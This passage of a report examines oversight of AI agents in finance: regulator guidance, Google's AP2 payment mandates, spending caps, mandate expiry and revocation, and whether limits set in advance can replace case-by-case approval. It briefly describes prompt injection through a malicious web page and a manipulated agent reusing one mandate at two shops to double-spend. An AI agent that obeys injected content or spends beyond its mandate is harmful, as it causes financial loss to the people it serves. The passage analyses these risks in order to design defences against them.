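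The warning is relevant to many firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The survey describes only these firms, but in most of their deployments a person is at least formally in charge. The 80% figure does not show how often that person disagrees with the agent, or is right to.

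The FCA's publication on good and poor practice creates no new requirements and does not prescribe a single approach, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Each firm therefore has to decide how to show that its oversight is meaningful. Results from planted errors would be fairly strong evidence, much stronger than a written policy or a log of approvals.

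Some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Tests of reviewers could become outdated in the same way. If the bank gives its invoice agent a new model, the agent might stop submitting duplicates and start misreading currencies. A good result from last spring, when the testers planted mostly duplicates, would then be weak evidence that reviewers can catch the new errors. The bank should update the planted errors and test again after any major change to the agent.

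According to Legal 500, the FCA also said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This could eventually let regulators compare firms, which they could not properly do with Citigroup's near misses. They will need to interpret the reports carefully, because a firm whose reviewers catch many errors will have more near misses to report than one whose reviewers notice nothing.

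Like the EDPS, the FCA is wary of systems that depend on reviewers to catch their errors. It thinks the firm should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). For example, if the bank's reviewers reject eight duplicate invoices a week, the policy check should compare invoice numbers more carefully and deny the duplicates itself. At six minutes a case, that would free 48 minutes a week for reviewers to spend on payments that need a phone call.

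## Can people keep control by setting limits in advance?

Once software can deny duplicate invoices by itself, a bank may wonder whether people still need to review individual payments. It could instead use a mandate, a recorded grant of authority that states what an agent may do, for whom and within what limits. A person signs the mandate once, software enforces it, and the agent acts without asking for further approval. A good mandate can cap the loss even when nobody is watching, but it can't ensure that each payment within the limits is sensible.

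### How AP2 records a buyer's authority

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, is now developing it into a standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two digitally signed records for each purchase. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the company that holds the buyer's card details what the agent may pay. Both refer to the same checkout, so a thief can't use a payment mandate for one purchase to pay for another.

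If the buyer is present, the agent fills the basket and the merchant signs an offer with the final price. The buyer sees that offer on a screen run by ordinary software, not an AI model. The buyer then approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The agent can obtain a payment credential only after this approval. This is an approval gate, like the one for the $2 million invoice.

A buyer who will be absent at the time of purchase approves conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, and the buyer signs "open" mandates listing the acceptable shoes, merchants and prices. These mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds the shoes for $95, it signs "closed" mandates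 for that purchase and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the card provider then check the purchase against the buyer's conditions.

| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The final basket and price | Conditions that a later purchase must meet |
| Who signs the final purchase | The buyer | The agent |
| If the buyer then does nothing | No purchase | The agent buys when it can meet the conditions |

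A merchant that can't check one of the conditions must refuse the purchase, but it can ask the buyer to come back and approve the final basket. AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign for the buyer after getting their consent. The merchant then has to trust that company to keep its signing key away from the agent.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to choose the worse of two acceptable pairs of shoes, the buyer should still pay no more than $100. The merchant and the card provider have to enforce the conditions with ordinary software, which makes this an architectural control.

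The design is weaker against a manipulated agent that tries to use the same open mandate at two shops at once and spend $190. AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent this. Card providers and payment networks may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. The documentation suggests that ordinary software could check each purchase before signing it with the agent's key. A firm should insist on this check, because otherwise the agent is partly responsible for enforcing its own limit.

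### A cap on each payment and a cap on the total

Suppose a company lets its invoice agent make payments of up to $5,000 each, and no more than 100 an hour. Both limits look modest, but together they permit:

**$5,000 × 100 = $500,000 an hour**

If a fault makes the agent pay false invoices at the maximum rate and someone finds it after 30 minutes, the company can lose $250,000. A total cap of $50,000 a day would stop the agent after ten payments of the maximum size. The greatest possible loss in a day is then:

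**the smaller of (cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the agent) and (daily cap)**

| Time until someone stops the agent | Greatest loss without a daily cap | Greatest loss with a $50,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 30 minutes | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 hours | $1 million | $50,000 |
| 8 hours | $4 million | $50,000 |

With the daily cap, the company knows the worst case before the day begins, rather than having the loss depend on how quickly a person reacts, as it did at Knight Capital.

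A $50,000 daily cap resets each day, however, so the company can lose $350,000 if nobody notices a fault for a week. A fault that begins just before midnight could also use up two days' caps within minutes. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this. To limit losses from a fault that lasts for days, the software can keep the agent stopped after it reaches the cap until someone has reviewed the payments and restarted it. That person makes one decision for each $50,000 instead of one for each payment, and can see patterns, such as ten invoices from the same new supplier, that someone reviewing payments one at a time might miss.

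A slow fraud can stay below both caps. A supplier that sends one false invoice for $4,800 every working day would collect $960,000 over 200 of those days. So the company still needs someone to compare payments with deliveries.

The cap also has to leave room for normal business. If the agent usually pays $30,000 a day but needs $120,000 at the end of the month, staff will ask for a higher cap. The increase should expire automatically, unlike the looser price threshold that Citigroup set in March 2020.

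A spending cap works for payments because a payment can't lose more than its own amount, but a trade can lose more than the value of the order. For example, an agent that sells $50,000 of shares short will lose more than $50,000 if the price more than doubles. A trading mandate therefore needs limits on positions and losses as well as on the value of orders.

### Who keeps the running total

Software can check a $5,000 limit on each payment by looking at that payment alone, but to check a $50,000 total budget it has to add up all the earlier ones too. AP2 has both kinds of limit, as well as a rule on how often an agent may reuse a mandate. The budget covers everything the agent spends under one mandate, so if the mandate allows two cards from different providers and each provider counts only its own payments, the agent could spend the budget twice.

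The total may also go unenforced. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, a small vendor's product that checks agents' payments, records AP2's budgets and reuse rules but does not yet enforce them. If a buyer relied on FARIGATE alone, nothing would enforce the $50,000 cap the buyer had signed. Before relying on a mandate, a firm should find out which company's software will block a payment that would take spending over the total.

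AP2's budget covers the life of a mandate, not each day, and its options for repeated use do not include an hourly limit. The company could create a daily cap by signing a new $50,000 mandate each morning that expires that evening, but it would have to be careful with the units. The limit on each payment is in cents, so $5,000 is written as 500,000, yet the documentation's example of this limit is 100.50. The budget has no stated unit, and its example, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the company's software recorded the budget as 5,000,000 cents and the card provider read the number as dollars, the cap would be $5 million. Citigroup's $444 billion basket began with a similar mix-up of units. The person signing should therefore see the cap as the card provider's software will interpret it.

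### A wrong purchase within the mandate

A purchase can meet every condition in the mandate and still not be what the buyer wanted. In another of AP2's examples, a buyer asks an agent for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone turns the phrase into a list of acceptable seats. If nobody does, the agent could buy two seats at the back for $980 and stay within the mandate. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can ask the buyer to confirm, but it has little reason to be unsure when the agent has requested specific seats.

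American Express has the same difficulty deciding which mistakes to pay for. It plans to protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, provided the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that this protection may not apply when the request uses subjective terms, such as "best" or "really nice". A customer who asked for the "best" seats might have to bear the loss. The company published a framework for recording customers' instructions on 13 October 2026, but no merchant or agent was using it yet.

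A business can write narrower mandates than a concertgoer can. It can list approved suppliers and require a matching purchase order for each invoice. The purchase order requirement would catch an invoice for goods nobody ordered, but not one for goods the company ordered by mistake.

### When conditions overtake a mandate

A mandate records what a person wanted when they signed it. Suppose that in January a company's treasurer lets an agent deposit up to $1 million a day at a particular bank. In March, news reports raise doubts about whether that bank is solvent. The agent keeps making deposits because the bank is still on the approved list and each deposit is within the limit.

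An expiry date reduces this risk. AP2's designers recommend making a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and their sample mandates expire after an hour. But the protocol also allows a mandate to cover 12 monthly payments, so a buyer could sign one that remains valid for most of a year. Very short-lived mandates need frequent renewal, and a treasurer who has to renew 30 of them every morning will probably stop reading them, much as reviewers tire of approving invoices.

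Another safeguard is a way to cancel the mandate early. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards group, criticises AP2 because a compromised agent can keep running until someone notices. The paper promotes a rival system and uses names from an older version of AP2, so some of its criticism may be out of date. But AP2 version 0.2 only recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates. Someone who no longer trusts an agent should not have to rely on that agent's software to stop it. The service that releases the money should check before each payment whether the person has withdrawn the mandate.

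The treasurer can also decide in advance which events should suspend the mandate, such as a cut in the bank's credit rating. This works for events the treasurer thought of and the software can detect. For other events, someone has to keep reading the news and know which agents each one affects.

### Agents that obey their limits and cause harm together

Two agents can each stay within their mandates and still leave their company short of cash. Suppose the company has $2 million in its current account and must pay $600,000 in wages on Friday. A purchasing agent pays $800,000 of invoices early to collect discounts, and a treasury agent moves $1 million into a 30-day deposit to earn more interest. That leaves only $200,000 for wages. Lower limits for each agent would have prevented this, but they would also have blocked early payments in weeks when the company had plenty of cash. A better rule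 would stop either agent from taking the account below $600,000 before payday.

When the agents belong to different firms, no firm can write such a rule. For example, 200 funds might each allow an agent to sell up to $10 million of the same shares if the price falls 3%. Each limit is small, but together they allow $2 billion of sales at once. If buyers want only $500 million near the current price, the price will fall further and may trigger sales by other agents. A fund that halves its own limit reduces the total by only $5 million.

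Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB that practices for individual firms are poorly suited to a risk that appears only when firms' actions are combined. It gives the example of a crypto crash in October 2025, when algorithms selling at the same time led to a reported $19.3 billion of forced sales. The example doesn't show whether the sellers were within their own limits, or how many were AI agents. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, often disagrees with Better Markets but also lists herding and correlated model failures as possible risks.

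Regulators can look for firms that use similar models, and exchanges can pause trading, ideally in all closely related markets at once.

### Should limits replace case-by-case approval?

*Illusion of Control*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that people should keep control mostly by setting limits in advance. It contends that people can't match the speed and autonomy of AI-driven markets, so their oversight is fragile and often illusory. It proposes circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints on the models, and agents that monitor themselves and refer only ambiguous cases to a person.

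The paper draws on Knight Capital and the Flash Crash, which are good evidence that people are too slow to interrupt fast trading. But nobody in either case had to approve each order before it went out. The failures are therefore evidence against relying on a person to watch, but much weaker evidence against requiring approval for a supplier payment that can wait a day at a cost of $438. Self-monitoring is the least convincing part of the proposal, because an agent that has accepted a false invoice as genuine won't flag it as ambiguous. A rule outside the agent that refers every recent change of bank details for review would still catch it.

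At Bank of England roundtables reported in February 2026, many firms also favoured automatic controls such as testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms know their own systems well, but automatic controls could also save them reviewers' wages, so their preference is only moderate evidence that these controls work better.

GFMA took a narrower position when it asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight, and said that automated controls may work well enough for lower-risk and internal uses. It also wants supervisors to judge human oversight by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists. Limits are easier to test than reviewers. A firm with a $5,000 payment limit can submit a $5,001 payment and see at once whether the software refuses it, whereas measuring how many errors a reviewer catches may require planting 200 errors. But this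 test doesn't show whether $5,000 was the right limit.

Better Markets wants people to keep approving consequential actions. It supports human approval and dual authorisation for financial transactions, especially those involving customers' money. It also proposes a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that handle such money, so a firm would have to justify the autonomy and provide suitable controls. It is sensible to put this burden on the firm, since the firm saves the cost of review while the customer may suffer the loss. But approvers can still let bad payments through if they all see the same misleading screen or have too many cases to review.

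A third response comes from GOLDAi, a company that sells control software. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that authority to act should stay outside the AI model, and that people should be accountable for designing the rules and handling referrals, not only for reviewing output as it appears. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent. Under the proposal, people would focus on decisions that affect thousands of payments. Mistakes would then matter more, because a badly written rule can let through every bad payment of the same kind, rather than the single one missed in a careless review. Changes to the rules therefore need a second approver and enough time for testing.

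A rough calculation suggests that each side is right about different payments. In the earlier example, reviewing a payment cost $6. Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, and the bank never recovers money it sends by mistake. A review is then worth its cost if:

**amount × 1/200 × 80% > $6**

The break-even amount is $1,500. Reviewing a $300 payment prevents an average loss of $1.20, while reviewing a $40,000 payment prevents $160. The threshold depends heavily on the error rate and on the quality of the review:

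| Share of payments that are wrong | Share of errors caught | Review is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 80% | $1,500 |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | $6,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | $150 |

The last row might describe payments to suppliers whose bank details have just changed. The calculation treats each error as separate, but a faulty agent can repeat the same $300 mistake hundreds of times. Unreviewed payments therefore need a cap on their total.

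### What the US guidance leaves out

US banking regulators have mostly left this choice to the banks. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It therefore does not cover the invoice agent, and most likely does not cover the program that enforces the agent's $50,000 cap. It would still cover a conventional statistical model that scores the same payments for fraud.

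Better Markets describes this as a widening gap between the use of agents and their supervision. The exclusion makes less practical difference than this suggests, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. In its text, the Federal Reserve also tells banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for excluded systems, and regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. But banks lack a shared description of good practice for agents. In April, the OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

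Meanwhile, a bank could voluntarily apply parts of the guidance to its mandates. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing the combined risk of models that interact or share assumptions, which would have revealed the conflict between the purchasing and treasury agents. It also recommends "effective challenge", critical review by independent experts with enough influence to change the result. For the invoice agent, the reviewer could be someone outside the payments team who asks why the daily cap is $50,000 when the agent normally spends $30,000, and who has the authority to lower it.
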